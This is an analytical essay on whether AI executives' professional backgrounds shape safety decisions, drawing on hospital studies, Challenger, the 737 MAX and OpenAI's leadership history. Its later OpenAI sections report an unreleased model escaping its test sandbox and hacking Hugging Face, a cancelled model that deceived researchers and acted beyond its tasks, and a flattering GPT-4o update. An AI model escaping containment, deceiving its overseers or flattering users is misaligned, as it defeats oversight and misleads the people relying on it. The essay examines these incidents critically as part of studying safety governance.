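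A company could make these judgements easier to compare by asking each senior leader to write down their estimates of p, r, H and C before discussing a release. If product leaders and scientists gave similar estimates of the danger but different estimates of the cost of delay, their incentives would more likely explain any disagreement. If they agreed on the cost but not on the danger, their backgrounds would be worth examining.

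## What studies of other industries found

Researchers can compare far more leaders in other industries than at frontier AI companies. They have studied hospitals most closely, because some have a doctor as chief executive and others have a professional manager, and because patient deaths are well recorded.

### Doctors and managers in hospitals

The best-known study, *Physician-leaders and hospital performance* (Goodall, 2011), looked up the chief executives of America's highest-ranked hospitals. It took the top 100 hospitals in each of cancer, digestive disorders and heart treatment from a 2009 ranking by *US News and World Report*. The three lists had 300 entries, with some hospitals on more than one. The study counted anyone with a medical degree as a doctor.

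Each hospital had a quality score out of 100. Staffing and equipment made up 30%, death rates and reputation among specialists made up most of the rest, and a separate patient safety index made up only 5%.

Hospitals run by doctors scored 8 to 9 points higher on average than those run by managers, or about two-thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the scores spread). Goodall put the advantage at about 25%. For cancer, the average score was 31.6 under doctors and 23.6 under managers. The result held after she allowed for the number of beds and when she left out hospitals that appeared on several lists. The leader's training accounted for only about 9% of the variation in cancer scores.

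The main weakness of Goodall's study is that it looked at a single moment, so it can't rule out that the best hospitals prefer to hire doctors. She acknowledged this but argued that such a preference would still be informative, because top hospitals can choose from the most candidates. The preference could also reflect prestige, since a famous hospital may want a famous doctor at its head. The sample also provides little evidence about ordinary hospitals. At the time, doctors ran only 235 of about 6,500 hospitals in the United States.

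Goodall's wider theory of expert leadership is that leaders should know their organisation's core business deeply. *The future of clinical leadership* (Goodall and Stoller, 2017) cites supporting studies of research universities, Formula 1 teams and basketball coaches. A short spell in the core business does not seem to be enough, as universities did worst over a ten-year period when their administrators had given up research early in their careers. Experts may also be better bosses. Among 35,000 British and American workers, those with expert bosses tended to be much more satisfied with their jobs.

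The theory's prediction for an AI company is less clear. The theory favours scientists if the core business is research, but it may favour product leaders if the core business is an app with hundreds of millions of users. Most of the evidence is also about performance rather than safety. An expert who helps a Formula 1 team win more races does not necessarily reduce its crashes. Similarly, a scientist might make an AI company better at building powerful models without making it more careful with them.

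### Reputation and safety records

Later studies using the same magazine's ratings support Goodall's finding. *Does physician leadership affect hospital quality, operational efficiency, and financial performance?* (Tasi, Keswani and Bozic, 2017) compared the 115 largest American hospitals. Those in systems run by doctors had higher ratings but similar revenue and profit margins. *Leadership Practices, Organization Structure, and Other Factors* (Sankisa, Tatum and colleagues, 2024) covered 546 hospital systems and independent hospitals, and allowed for size and whether they were run for profit. The odds of a higher rank were 1.59 times as high with a doctor in charge.

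Sarto and Veronesi (2016), in *Clinical leadership and hospital performance*, reviewed 18 studies from several countries. All but one of the studies on quality of care had results that favoured clinicians in leadership roles, which included board seats as well as the top job. However, some research suggested that doctors without management training were worse at handling money.

The American ranking is a flawed measure of safety because it depends partly on each hospital's reputation among doctors. A distinguished doctor in charge could improve that reputation without making any patient safer. Studies that used safety records instead have found little or no advantage to having a doctor in charge.

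*Comparison of Quality Measures From US Hospitals* (See, Shreve and colleagues, 2022) used safety grades from the Leapfrog Group, a non-profit. In spring 2019, 34% of hospitals run by doctors got an A, compared with 33% of the others. Patients were more willing to recommend the hospitals run by doctors, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for size, region and ownership. Each sample included only about 30% of American hospitals, and the margins of error don't rule out a modest effect in either direction.

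Razick, Monroe and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Chief Executive Officer (CEO)'s Educational Background Have an Impact*, found similar average safety grades at 172 academic hospitals, whatever degree the chief executive held. Moores looked at infections, deaths and readmissions at 190 randomly chosen hospitals, half run by doctors. He did not find strong support for his hypothesis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Viewpoint*.

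| Study | American hospitals compared | Measure | Result under doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodall | Top 100 in each of three specialties | Magazine's quality score | 8 to 9 points higher |
| Tasi and colleagues | 115 largest | Magazine's quality ratings | Higher |
| Sankisa and colleagues | 546 systems and independent hospitals | Rank based on the magazine's scores | Higher |
| See and colleagues | 1,824 with safety grades | Leapfrog safety grade | No significant difference |
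| Razick and colleagues | 172 academic hospitals | Leapfrog safety grade | Similar |
| Moores, in Becker's Hospital Review | 190 chosen at random | Infections, deaths and readmissions | No strong evidence of a difference |

AI companies could have the same problem. If experts trust a company partly because a scientist runs it, their trust is not independent evidence that scientists run companies more safely.

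### Hospitals that changed their leaders

Studies that follow hospitals through a change of leader give better evidence of cause and effect. In 2003, after a scandal over illegal payments to officials, Chile's Congress introduced open competitions for senior public jobs and raised their pay. Muñoz and Otero (2025), in *Managers and Public Hospital Performance*, studied 182 public hospitals between 2005 and 2019, 88 of which adopted the new system at different times. They compared the change in death rates at each adopting hospital with the change at hospitals that had not yet adopted the system.

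Death rates fell by about 8% over the three years after adoption. About 2.6% of patients had died in hospital before the reform, so this is roughly two fewer deaths per 1,000 admissions. Deaths at neighbouring hospitals and at home did not rise, which suggests that hospitals did not achieve this by turning away the sickest patients.

Doctors ran 99% of the public hospitals in 2004, but by 2019 they ran only 53% of those that had adopted the reform. Death rates did not rise, which suggests that medical expertise is not the main thing a chief executive needs. How much they fell depended on whether the new chief had studied management. They fell by about 9% under doctors with management training and 8% under other people with it, a difference well within the range of chance. They fell by about 3% under new chiefs without such training, which could also have been chance.

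Muñoz and Otero could not fully separate the effect of better selection from that of higher pay, because the reform also raised chief executives' pay by about 25%. But performance did not improve in the few hospitals that reappointed their existing chief under the new system, so higher pay alone probably doesn't explain the result. Another possibility is that good managers are more likely to study management, and the courses taught them little.

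*The Impact of CEOs in the Public Sector* (Janke, Propper and Sadun, 2019) raises doubts about whether chief executives matter much. The study followed chief executives who moved between large public hospitals in England. If a leader has an effect, similar changes should appear at each hospital that person runs. The researchers found little evidence of this in clinical results, finances or staff satisfaction, even though some chief executives consistently earned more than others. Many stayed only briefly in each post, which may have given them too little time to change an organisation with thousands of staff.

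A leader's background may also affect how they respond to a new rule. Starting in 2012, the American government cut payments to hospitals that readmitted too many patients soon after treatment, and rewarded hospitals for better care. *Profit Pressures in Nonprofit Care* (Glenn, 2026) compared non-profit hospitals that always had a doctor among their top executives with those that never did, giving more weight to hospitals whose earlier trends were similar.

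Hospitals with and without doctors at the top both reduced readmissions, but those without reduced them by 0.3 percentage points more, from a rate of about 21%. The gap was 0.6 points where doctors made up more than a fifth of the executive team. Glenn suggests that doctors cared about quality before anyone paid for it, while other executives responded more to the money. She found no clear difference in death rates, or when she considered only the chief executive's background.

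This comparison also has weaknesses. Only 62 hospitals always had a doctor among their executives, and these tended to be larger and more academic than the rest. Readmissions are also easier to manipulate than deaths. Glenn cites an earlier estimate that about 40% of the overall fall in readmissions came from hospitals being selective about patients. A leader who responds strongly to a safety target may therefore improve the measured result more than actual safety.

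### Car recalls

The car industry seems like a good place to look for a link between a leader's background and safety, because carmakers have to announce recalls publicly. Martins and Pires examined 2,576 recalls in the American car industry between 2010 and 2021. They used an event study, which compares the change in a company's share price after an announcement with the change investors would have expected from the market's movements. If a share was expected to rise by 0.5% but fell by 1%, the abnormal return is −1.5%.

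*How does CEO background affect stock market returns around product recall announcements?* found that share prices fell less after a recall if the chief executive had come from inside the company or was a specialist in its core work. But when the recall was severe, share prices fell more under a specialist, apparently because investors had not expected such a serious fault. An earlier analysis of the same recalls, *Do CEO Characteristics Matter in Product Recalls?* (2023), found that share prices fell less if the chief executive had a background in either operations or marketing.

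These results are about investors' confidence in a leader, and they don't show whose cars were safer. Investors may believe, perhaps wrongly, that a specialist will fix a fault quickly.

Counting recalls would not solve this problem, because a recall requires both a fault and a company willing to find and admit it. Suppose a careful carmaker sells cars with 10 dangerous faults and issues recalls for eight of them, while a careless rival sells cars with 20 and issues recalls for five. The careful company has more recalls but leaves two dangerous faults on the road, compared with the rival's 15.

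The same is true of AI companies that withdraw models or publish reports of dangerous behaviour. A company with no such incidents may have tested its models thoroughly before release, or may not have looked for problems afterwards.

### Marketing and social responsibility

Some evidence directly contradicts the idea that people from sales and marketing care less about the public. *Marketing experience of CEOs and corporate social performance* (Janani, Christopher and colleagues, 2021) covers 3,569 chief executives at 1,999 American public companies from 2001 to 2016. The researchers measured each company's social performance using independent ratings of its strengths and failings in areas such as human rights, the environment and the community.

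They measured how much of a leader's career had been in marketing, including sales, with this formula:

marketing intensity = ln(years in marketing + 1) ÷ ln(total years of experience + 1)

The logarithms give the first few years the most weight. Someone with 24 years of experience scores 0.22 if one of those years was in marketing and 0.72 if nine were.

Companies whose leaders had more marketing experience had better social ratings. General management experience had a weaker link to these ratings. Experience in finance or operations had no positive link, and, surprisingly, neither did earlier jobs in corporate social responsibility. Janani and colleagues argue that marketing teaches people to consider many groups outside the company and to value the company's reputation.

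Marketing experience early in a career was most strongly linked to the ratings, which fits the idea that people keep habits they form at work. The link was also stronger where leaders had more discretion, as Hambrick and Finkelstein's theory predicts.

But a social rating is a poor substitute for a safety record, because a leader who cares about reputation may spend money on visible good works and still miss a hidden danger in a product. Janani and colleagues set out to compare marketing with finance, operations, law, social responsibility and general management, not with research, so their main result does not show whether a marketer or a scientist would be more responsible. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that a commercial career leads to indifference.

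### The Challenger launch

The official investigation of the space shuttle Challenger shows, as large studies rarely do, what happens when a leader has to decide whether something is safe enough. A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, published its report in June 1986, less than five months after the shuttle broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, held a conference call with NASA. They worried that cold weather would stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Robert Lund, the company's vice-president of engineering, agreed and recommended waiting until the joints were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. NASA managers objected strongly. George Hardy, a senior NASA manager in science and engineering, said the recommendation appalled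 him.

Thiokol's staff left the call for about half an hour to talk in private. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing against the launch. Jerald Mason, a more senior executive, then told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Lund changed his vote, and Thiokol told NASA it could go ahead.

Lund's background was the same as it had been half an hour earlier, but Mason had asked him to think about the decision in a different role. The burden of proof had also changed. Lund told the commission that Thiokol normally had to show a launch was safe, but that night its staff felt they had to prove it was unsafe. The commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

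Boisjoly and Thompson were also engineers and had seen the same evidence, but they did not have to vote as managers, and they opposed the launch to the end. This suggests that a leader's role can quickly overcome the caution learned in a technical career. The comparison is imperfect, because companies may promote engineers who are more willing to compromise.

Technical training did not guarantee good analysis either. O-rings had shown heat damage on all four earlier flights with joints below 65°F (18°C), but on only three of the 20 warmer flights. NASA and Thiokol both employed many engineers, but the commission found that neither had analysed the full record carefully enough to notice this pattern.

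### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, would probably count as an engineering leader, since he had two degrees in aerospace subjects and had spent his career at the company, starting as an engineer.

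However, Boeing had launched the 737 MAX in 2011 under James McNerney, a business leader who had worked at Procter & Gamble, McKinsey, General Electric and 3M. Airbus was selling a more fuel-efficient rival, and Boeing wanted to respond quickly. Muilenburg took over in 2015, two years before the aircraft entered service.

The House of Representatives' transportation committee investigation, published in 2020, gives some support to blaming either kind of leader. Under McNerney, in 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and found the result catastrophic. Under Muilenburg, in 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the aircraft's tail and got the regulator's agreement to leave it out of the pilots' manual. It also kept the aircraft in service after the first crash.

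The committee blamed wrong technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its management, poor government oversight and pressure to compete with Airbus. Replacing a business leader with Muilenburg, an engineer, did not solve these problems. But he inherited the design, the schedule and the competition with Airbus, and he may not have known the details of one piece of software. The case is therefore weak evidence of what engineers do when they can start from scratch.

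Challenger and the 737 MAX are famous because they ended in disaster. Investigators don't write long reports on launches that a cautious engineer delayed, so these cases cannot show how often technical leaders prevent accidents.

### Which findings carry over to AI companies

The size of Goodall's result doesn't show how large any effect would be in AI, because her measure depended partly on reputation, and the advantage largely disappears when researchers use safety records. Even a real effect of that size would be almost impossible to detect among frontier AI companies. With four companies run by scientists and five by others, a gap would have to be about 1.6 standard deviations to be significant in an ordinary statistical test, and Goodall's was about 0.67. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, researchers would need about 36 companies of each kind.

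Experts also have less experience to draw on when a hazard is new. Doctors learn from many patients, and their profession has long experience of what goes wrong in hospitals. AI researchers understand how models work, but nobody has long experience of the catastrophes that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. A scientist may be better at judging whether a test of a model is sound, but there is less reason to trust their intuition about how likely a catastrophe is.

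The English finding that hospital chiefs make little difference may not apply well to AI companies for another reason. A hospital's death rate depends on thousands of treatments its chief executive never sees. At OpenAI and Anthropic, the chief executive can personally approve or stop a model's release, so their judgement could matter more.

The Chilean study is more useful because it shows that leaders can have both technical and managerial training. Doctors who had studied management did about as well as other trained managers. An AI company might similarly benefit from a scientist who has learned to run a large organisation. It might do just as well under a good manager who listens to scientists.

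Glenn's results suggest that new rules could narrow or even reverse a difference between leaders. If governments penalised companies for measurable safety failures, business leaders might respond faster than scientists who thought they were already doing enough. But AI companies choose many of their own tests, so they would also have many ways to improve their scores without making their models safer.

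The lesson about roles from Challenger probably applies best to AI companies, because it does not depend on the technology. Jared Kaplan is both Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and its chief science officer, so he may have to judge the safety of a model that his research helped create and his company needs to sell. His training as a physicist may help him understand the evidence, but it does not remove this conflict of interest.

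## OpenAI's safety decisions under changing leaders

OpenAI offers a partial test of whether a leader's background affects safety decisions, because control of its products passed from Fidji Simo, a product leader, to Greg Brockman, an engineering leader, in 2026. Sam Altman, a business leader, was chief executive before and after that change and during every episode below, except for a few days in November 2023. The test therefore mostly concerns the backgrounds of the people around him.

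Much of what outsiders know about the earlier years comes from sworn testimony. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a rival, sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the company's non-profit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The jury sided with OpenAI and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The lawsuit was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle whether its models were safe to release. One OpenAI employee testified that Musk had called him a "jackass" for challenging him on safety.

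### ChatGPT and the dismissal of Altman

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, its senior leaders had different backgrounds. Altman came from business, technology chief Mira Murati from product, Brockman from engineering, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever from research.

In September 2026, Brockman explained the launch of ChatGPT in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in about August 2022 and was sure it would change the world. It released ChatGPT first, using an older model, so that its engineers could practise serving a language model to the public. Brockman didn't expect ChatGPT to succeed, because the company had been paying about 200 testers to use it.

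At the trial, the main complaint about ChatGPT's launch was that Altman had not informed the board, not that the product was dangerous. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, so she was not a neutral witness. But Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who was on the board from 2018 to 2023, also said Altman had failed to inform the board, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

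OpenAI was much slower to release GPT-4, which it held back until March 2023. Brockman said the delay lasted six months, and OpenAI said at the time that it had spent the time making the model safer. The same four leaders released one model with little ceremony and held back the other, so their backgrounds can't explain the difference. They probably treated the models differently because of how powerful they thought each one was.

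At least one early release went ahead despite the delay. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She did not think this model posed a huge risk, but she wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful. According to TechCrunch, the release was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's board of directors to dismiss Altman.

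Musk's lawyer made a more serious accusation, that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others it didn't need one. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was asked to assume this was true. Schizer testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour. His opinion was about a board's duties, so it is not evidence that the accusation was correct.

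Sutskever was the only AI scientist among the four directors who voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023. McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, were technology entrepreneurs, and Helen Toner was an AI policy researcher. Two of the four votes therefore came from people with business careers, which does not fit well with the expectation that scientists restrain businesspeople.

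The directors said they were concerned about Altman's honesty. McCauley testified that they had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what he told them, and that he had resisted oversight. Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Murati testified that Altman had sometimes deceived her and had undermined her as technology chief. But she still wanted him to stay, and she pressed the board to justify its decision more fully because she feared the company would fall apart.

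Brockman resigned in protest. Hundreds of employees signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman returned within days. The employees also had a financial reason to want stability, because OpenAI was about to let them sell some of their shares. All but one of the directors who had voted against Altman left the board. Campbell said she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience".

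Brockman gave Stratechery a different explanation for the crisis. He blamed interpersonal tensions that the company had not addressed early enough, and saw no direct link to ChatGPT's success. He was Altman's closest ally, so he has a reason to prefer an explanation in which nobody was careless about safety. Both accounts could be true. Whatever caused the mistrust, directors who can't rely on what the chief executive tells them would struggle to reverse a dangerous release.

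### GPT-4o and the flattering update

Altman and Murati were still in charge when OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, the Washington Post reported that the company had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week and had invited staff to a launch party before it knew the results. One employee told the Post that OpenAI had "basically failed at the process". OpenAI said it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

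Jan Leike, a machine-learning researcher, resigned that week. He and Sutskever, who also left, had led the Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to keep future AI systems under human control. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power. Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and promised to do it. OpenAI then broke up the team.

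Later in 2024, OpenAI also disbanded Campbell's team, which studied how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence. She told the court that people at OpenAI had often talked about safety when she joined, but "over time it became more like a product-focused organization". Under cross-examination, she agreed that building artificial general intelligence would probably take a lot of money. She also said that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI.

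Campbell and Leike describe the same change, which both saw firsthand. But both had lost disputes over resources, and people who lose such disputes are more likely to talk about them than people who win. Altman's background alone doesn't explain the change well, because he had the same background when the company was still focused on research. ChatGPT's success explains it better. A scientist in Altman's place might have reacted differently to that success, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

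In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. The company said it had given more weight to good results from a user trial than to the unease of some expert testers. This episode fits the argument against product leaders better than any other.

However, the update came out before Simo joined the company. Kevin Weil, who had once run product at Instagram, was chief product officer at the time, and Mark Chen was chief research officer. Researchers had helped build the training signal that probably made the problem worse, and OpenAI's account does not name anyone who approved the launch. Largely the same people who had ignored testers' impressions promised afterwards to let those impressions block a release.

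### Simo in charge of products

Simo began running OpenAI's applications business in August 2025. Her task was to turn ChatGPT into a large consumer service that could compete with Google and earn money from advertising, according to *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, The Verge's interview with its senior AI reporter, Hayden Field.

The best-documented safety decisions of this period were about teenagers, including parental controls and work on predicting users' ages. They fit Simo's experience at Facebook, but almost any leader would have felt pressure to act. OpenAI announced the parental controls within days of a lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT.

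Altman had kept the safety teams under himself, so Simo was not in charge of decisions about severe risks. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, and Altman said the appointment would help him "sleep better tonight". Simo's tenure therefore gives little evidence about whether a product leader would release a model that could help someone build a weapon.

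She went on medical leave in April 2026 after a relapse of a chronic illness that affects circulation. Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) quoted a note to staff in which she wrote that she had put off medical tests to avoid missing a day of work. She gave up the post in July.

Simo left because she was ill, not because of a dispute about safety, which makes the comparison with her successor more useful. When a board replaces a leader because of a scandal, any improvement afterwards might come from the scandal rather than from the new leader. Simo's departure was closer to a chance event, but OpenAI still chose who would take over her work, a co-founder whom Altman trusted more than almost anyone else.

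### Brockman and the Hugging Face breach

By August 2026 Brockman ran the consumer and business products as well as the computing infrastructure. Field's interviewer listed seven senior people who had left since April, including the chief revenue officer, and asked whether Brockman had taken over all their roles. Field replied, "More or less," although some of the departures had added little to Brockman's power. She thought the departures had created a vacuum and doubted that he had planned it.

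A label like "engineering leader" leaves out part of Brockman's background. His career taught him to work fast. He told Stratechery that his team at Stripe once finished a connection to the credit card networks in a 24-hour sprint, although they had expected it to take nine months. But he had also run a weekly reading group there on the long-term future of AI, and had wanted to help the technology "go slightly better".

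Brockman also described how he decides when to trust a machine. A month before a deadline, OpenAI's chip designers had improvements that one of its models had made. They could verify that the design was correct but did not yet understand everything the model had done. They chose to spend the month getting more improvements and to study the changes afterwards. Brockman thought this was acceptable because the checks were good enough, which is sensible reasoning as long as the checks work.

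In mid-2026, one set of checks failed badly when an unreleased model that OpenAI was testing escaped its sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. The model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Chen later traced this and other hacks by OpenAI's agents to one cluster of testing in May and June.

Two employees had warned top executives by email months earlier that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Executives told them that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The emails are stronger evidence than a former employee's memory, because reporters saw them and the employees wrote them before anything had gone wrong.

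The warnings are hard to blame on one kind of leader. They may date from Simo's last months as well as Brockman's first, and neither of them ran research. The executives cited a launch date, which is a commercial concern, but it affected tests that researchers were running.

Brockman first responded by talking about the technology. At a roundtable in July, he suggested that models were becoming so capable that companies were struggling to measure everything they could do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In a fuller defence to Stratechery in September, he said that the model had been in a sandbox and that some of OpenAI's best engineers had designed a much more secure one in early 2026. He added that using AI to search for weaknesses a few months sooner would have achieved much less, because the models were less capable then.

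The interviewer objected that OpenAI had been talking about the danger of AI hackers since February but had not used its models to test its own sandbox. Brockman conceded that a couple of months earlier might also have been the right time to do so. The interviewer has the stronger argument, because a model capable of breaking out of the sandbox could presumably have helped find the hole in it.

After the breach, OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and used its new Astra model to look for weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. Altman said that the company had slowed some of its most advanced research and delayed a large training run. Altman, the business leader, publicly defended the most expensive delay, telling Sources in *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash* that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's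 momentum."

### Safety staff move into research

In July 2026, Johannes Heidecke left OpenAI after about two years as head of safety systems. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst, and his work included testing models for dangerous capabilities. According to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, Chen told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Glaese, a researcher, had previously worked at DeepMind on making chatbots follow rules. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. OpenAI had now put its safety organisation under someone from research twice in less than two years.

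### A cancelled model and more departures

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of September 2026 and two related models, Sol and Luna, a few weeks later. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, called the pace "breakneck".

OpenAI then cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The company had expected the model to do harder tasks with less human help. Gangwar reported that in internal tests, the model tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI confirmed that it was worried about whether the model would stay within authorised limits and report accurately on what it had done (Geo News, *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns*, 2026). Jain told The Wall Street Journal that the model fell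 short of the company's standards (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026).

This is the clearest case of OpenAI putting safety evidence ahead of a launch plan. At the time, an engineering leader was responsible for products, and safety staff reported to research. Jain explained the decision publicly, but Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release, and OpenAI has not made clear how the leaders divided responsibility for this one.

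OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to cancel the model. A model that lies about its work and opens apps without permission is a bad product, especially for the businesses OpenAI wanted as customers. After the summer's hacks, another incident would have done the company a lot of damage. A scientist worried about safety and a salesperson worried about refunds could easily have agreed on the decision.

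The cancellation did not satisfy everyone. David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, had resigned by early October and published his reasons in The Atlantic. He wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" but that this no longer works as AI becomes more capable (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He called his former colleagues smart and hard-working but thought they were not taking enough care as the company "sprints from one launch to the next".

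Robinson wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing, working more with outside testers, and monitoring its models better while they run. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

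Leike complained that products came before safety, which suggests that researchers should have more power. Robinson instead objected to learning by trial and error, which is as common in research and engineering as in product management. Brockman, for example, has prominently supported releasing systems and responding to what happens. If Robinson is right, OpenAI lacks the experience of people who have run dangerous industrial plants, and none of its recent leaders has that background.

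Soon afterwards, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The company said a thorough investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a published letter to the company's leaders, the three argued that their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Both claims could be correct, because a dismissal can be justified and still make the remaining staff afraid to speak up.

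The tension continued in November, when The Information described Brockman as pushing OpenAI towards cybersecurity and "a Showdown Over AI Safety". Later that month, Axios reported that staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic feared their newest internal models were too powerful to use safely, and accused management of putting the AI race ahead of safety, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. A scientist runs Anthropic, so having a scientist as chief executive evidently does not prevent this accusation.

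### Did the change of leader matter?

OpenAI's known safety decisions looked more cautious under Brockman than under Simo. Under Brockman, the company slowed research, moved engineers to security and cancelled a model that was nearly ready. Its worst known safety failure also happened during that time, so his record could be used either to praise engineers as leaders or to criticise them.

The timing suggests that neither reading is right. Brockman, an engineer, took over Simo's product work in April and was leading it both before and after the breach. If his background had made OpenAI more careful, the change should have begun soon after he took over. But the company was still running badly contained tests in May and June, and most of the restraint that outsiders know about came after the breach.

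Anthropic kept Dario Amodei as chief executive in 2026, but in September both he and Altman called for AI development to slow down, as NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported. If leaders with different backgrounds become more worried at the same time, the cause is more likely to be something they are both seeing than a new head of product at one of the companies.

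Several other things changed at OpenAI between Simo's period and Brockman's:

- Its main rival changed. Simo's task was to challenge Google for consumers, but by August 2026 Anthropic was ahead in selling to businesses and reportedly had higher revenue in the second quarter.
- OpenAI looked for money in different places. It cut side projects, including its video app Sora, and concentrated on coding and business customers, although it later gave consumer products and hardware more weight again.
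- The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which encouraged it to cut costs and simplify its management. It decided in September to delay the sale, but by December Brockman was telling staff that revenue was the most important business measure.
- The models became much better at hacking. Brockman said that cyber models had gone from "not that useful" to "incredibly capable", so a badly contained test could do far more damage.

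Some of these changes push towards haste and others towards caution. A company that has fallen behind a rival loses more by delaying. A planned share sale can make managers hurry to show growth, but it also makes them afraid of a scandal. More capable models raise the possible harm from each mistake, which gives leaders who take that harm seriously a reason to wait. With only one company and one handover to study, no one can separate these effects from the effect of Brockman's background.

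Background may have influenced the kind of safety work that OpenAI did more than the amount. As one might expect from their backgrounds, Simo, a former head of Facebook's main app, oversaw the introduction of parental controls, and Brockman, a former technology chief, oversaw the move of a quarter of the production engineers to security. A simpler explanation is that each response was an obvious answer to the problem at hand, which was a lawsuit about a teenager in Simo's period and a hacked company in Brockman's. Separating the two explanations would require seeing how a product leader handled a security breach, or how an engineer responded to a teenager being harmed.

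Brockman says that safety has become a requirement alongside capability. He told Stratechery that safety, security and alignment (making a model do what people intend) were "becoming almost the bottleneck to development". He said this just before a major launch, while trying to reassure customers, but OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month later makes his claim more believable. His December instructions on revenue will make the next cancellation harder to justify, which will test the claim.

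### Reporting to the head of research

The reorganisation of July 2026 may matter more than any leader's background, because it changed who can overrule the safety staff. In 2025 Altman told employees that the safety systems team reported directly to him. The head of safety systems now reports to Glaese in the research organisation, which Chen runs. A warning can still reach Altman through the company's Safety Advisory Group, but whoever writes it depends on research managers for promotion, staff and computing power.

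This arrangement makes sense because safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can find problems early, when they are easier to fix than just before a launch. They also get better access to the model and are likely to know about planned changes. They are further from the people with sales targets, too. If testers had felt uneasy about a flattering update in 2026, for example, their boss would not have been someone whose success depended on how many people used ChatGPT.

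But research leaders also have targets. They want better models, and they need the same computing power that safety tests use. Field said that executives at OpenAI had repeatedly struggled to divide it between research and products. When safety and research share a boss, the first argument over computing power may take place inside one department, where neither Altman nor the board sees it. The boss may also have to decide whether her own organisation's model is too dangerous to continue, a conflict Jared Kaplan also has at Anthropic.

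Safety staff at OpenAI are therefore probably more independent of the product side than they would be under a head of product, but less independent of research than they would be under Altman or the board. Which kind of independence matters more depends on where the danger comes from. The flattering update was partly a product problem, because OpenAI gave user ratings too much weight. The Hugging Face breach started in OpenAI's own tests of an unreleased model. As models become more dangerous during training and testing, independence from research becomes more valuable.

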